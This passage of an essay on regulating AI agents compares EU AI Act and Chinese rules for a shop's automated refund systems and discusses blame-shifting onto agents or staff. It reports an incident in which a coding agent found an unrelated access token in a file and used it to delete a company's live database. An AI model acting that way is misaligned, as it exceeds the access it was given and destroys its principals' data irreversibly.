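Suppose the shop built C and D itself, using another company's model, and sells kettles to customers in the EU and China. In the EU, the shop is then responsible for the system, and the model's developer has separate duties for the model.

| Rule | What it depends on | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** tell people that they are dealing with AI | Interacting with people | Applies | Applies |
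| **EU:** no harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Being an AI system, and what it does | Applies | Applies |
| **EU:** requirements for high-risk systems | Sector and use | Not for kettle refunds | Not for kettle refunds |
| **EU:** data protection law | Using personal data | Applies | Applies |
| **China:** the Opinions as a whole | Being an agent | Probably apply | Apply |
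| **China:** limits on decision-making authority | Who authorises the action | Refunds need a person's authorisation | D decides within limits set in advance |
| **China:** filing, testing and recalls | Sensitive sector or key industry | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Only the Chinese document depends on the label "agent". In the EU, the shop would have the same duties if it called D a refund assistant or a workflow. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, so a message signed "Robin" may need a note that Robin is software.

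The approval step matters most under the Chinese text. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those that need a user's authorisation, and those an agent can make autonomously. C's refunds fall into the second group and D's into the third. Users must keep the right to know and the final say, and an agent must not exceed what they have authorised. If the shop is the user, it can meet these requirements by setting D's limit at $30, reading the logs and keeping the power to reverse a decision. If the customer is the user, it is much less clear what a final say over the shop's money would mean.

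Human involvement could also matter under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It is doubtful whether $30 is significant enough, though a customer with a legal right to the money might argue that a refusal has a legal effect. C has no advantage over D here, because its employee only approves refunds and no one considers a refusal before it reaches the customer. To change that, the shop would have to send refusals to staff as well.

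A new use can affect which rules apply more than the approval step does. Suppose the shop lets D decide which customers may pay for a kettle in instalments, and has C do the same with an employee approving each decision. The model, tools and harness could stay almost the same. But assessing a person's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use under the AI Act, so both systems would face additional requirements from 2 December 2027. In China, the new use would probably move them towards the sectors where regulators decide which uses to permit.

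### Wide definitions and ways around narrow ones

Article 3(1) covers even A, but this does little harm because few duties apply to a system just because it is an AI system. A wide definition is safest when the most demanding duties depend on something more specific, such as whether the system is used to hire people or assess credit.

A narrow definition gives companies a reason to split a product into parts that each fall outside it. The shop could divide D into a model that only "recommends" refunds and a script that pays every recommended refund a second later. Customers would notice no difference, but the shop could then argue that neither part has all five capabilities in the Chinese definition, because the model doesn't execute anything and the script doesn't decide anything. A rule can prevent this by covering "a system or combination of systems" and treating everything between the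 complaint and the payment as part of what it covers.

A drafter worried about unreviewed refunds might write, "A trader must keep a record of every payment to a consumer that software makes without a person deciding on that payment." This covers D, including the version split in two. It excludes C as long as the employee really decides, and it excludes a payroll program because employees aren't consumers. The rule also covers an old script that automatically refunds cancelled orders. That may be wider than the drafter intended, but keeping a record is cheap. If the duty were an expensive audit, the drafter would need to add a minimum payment amount or exempt software that follows fixed rules.

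The word "decide" still leaves room for argument. An employee who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day may not be deciding anything, so a regulator might ask for evidence, such as how long each approval takes and how often staff refuse.

### "The agent did it"

Describing an agent as autonomous can also help a company avoid blame. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. Saying "the agent went rogue" fairly conveys how surprised people were, but it leaves out that the agent could read a file where somebody had stored a token that could delete live data. According to Brinsa, the chairman of the US Federal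 Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Many managers seem to share this concern. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

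The article adds that a company can also shift the blame onto an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The employee who approves C's refunds could easily become one. If that employee has ten seconds for each request and can't see the order record, the approval records who signed off but adds very little control. The shop should give the employee the record, enough time and the power to refuse, and its written policy should state that the shop is responsible for any mistaken refund the employee had no real chance to catch.
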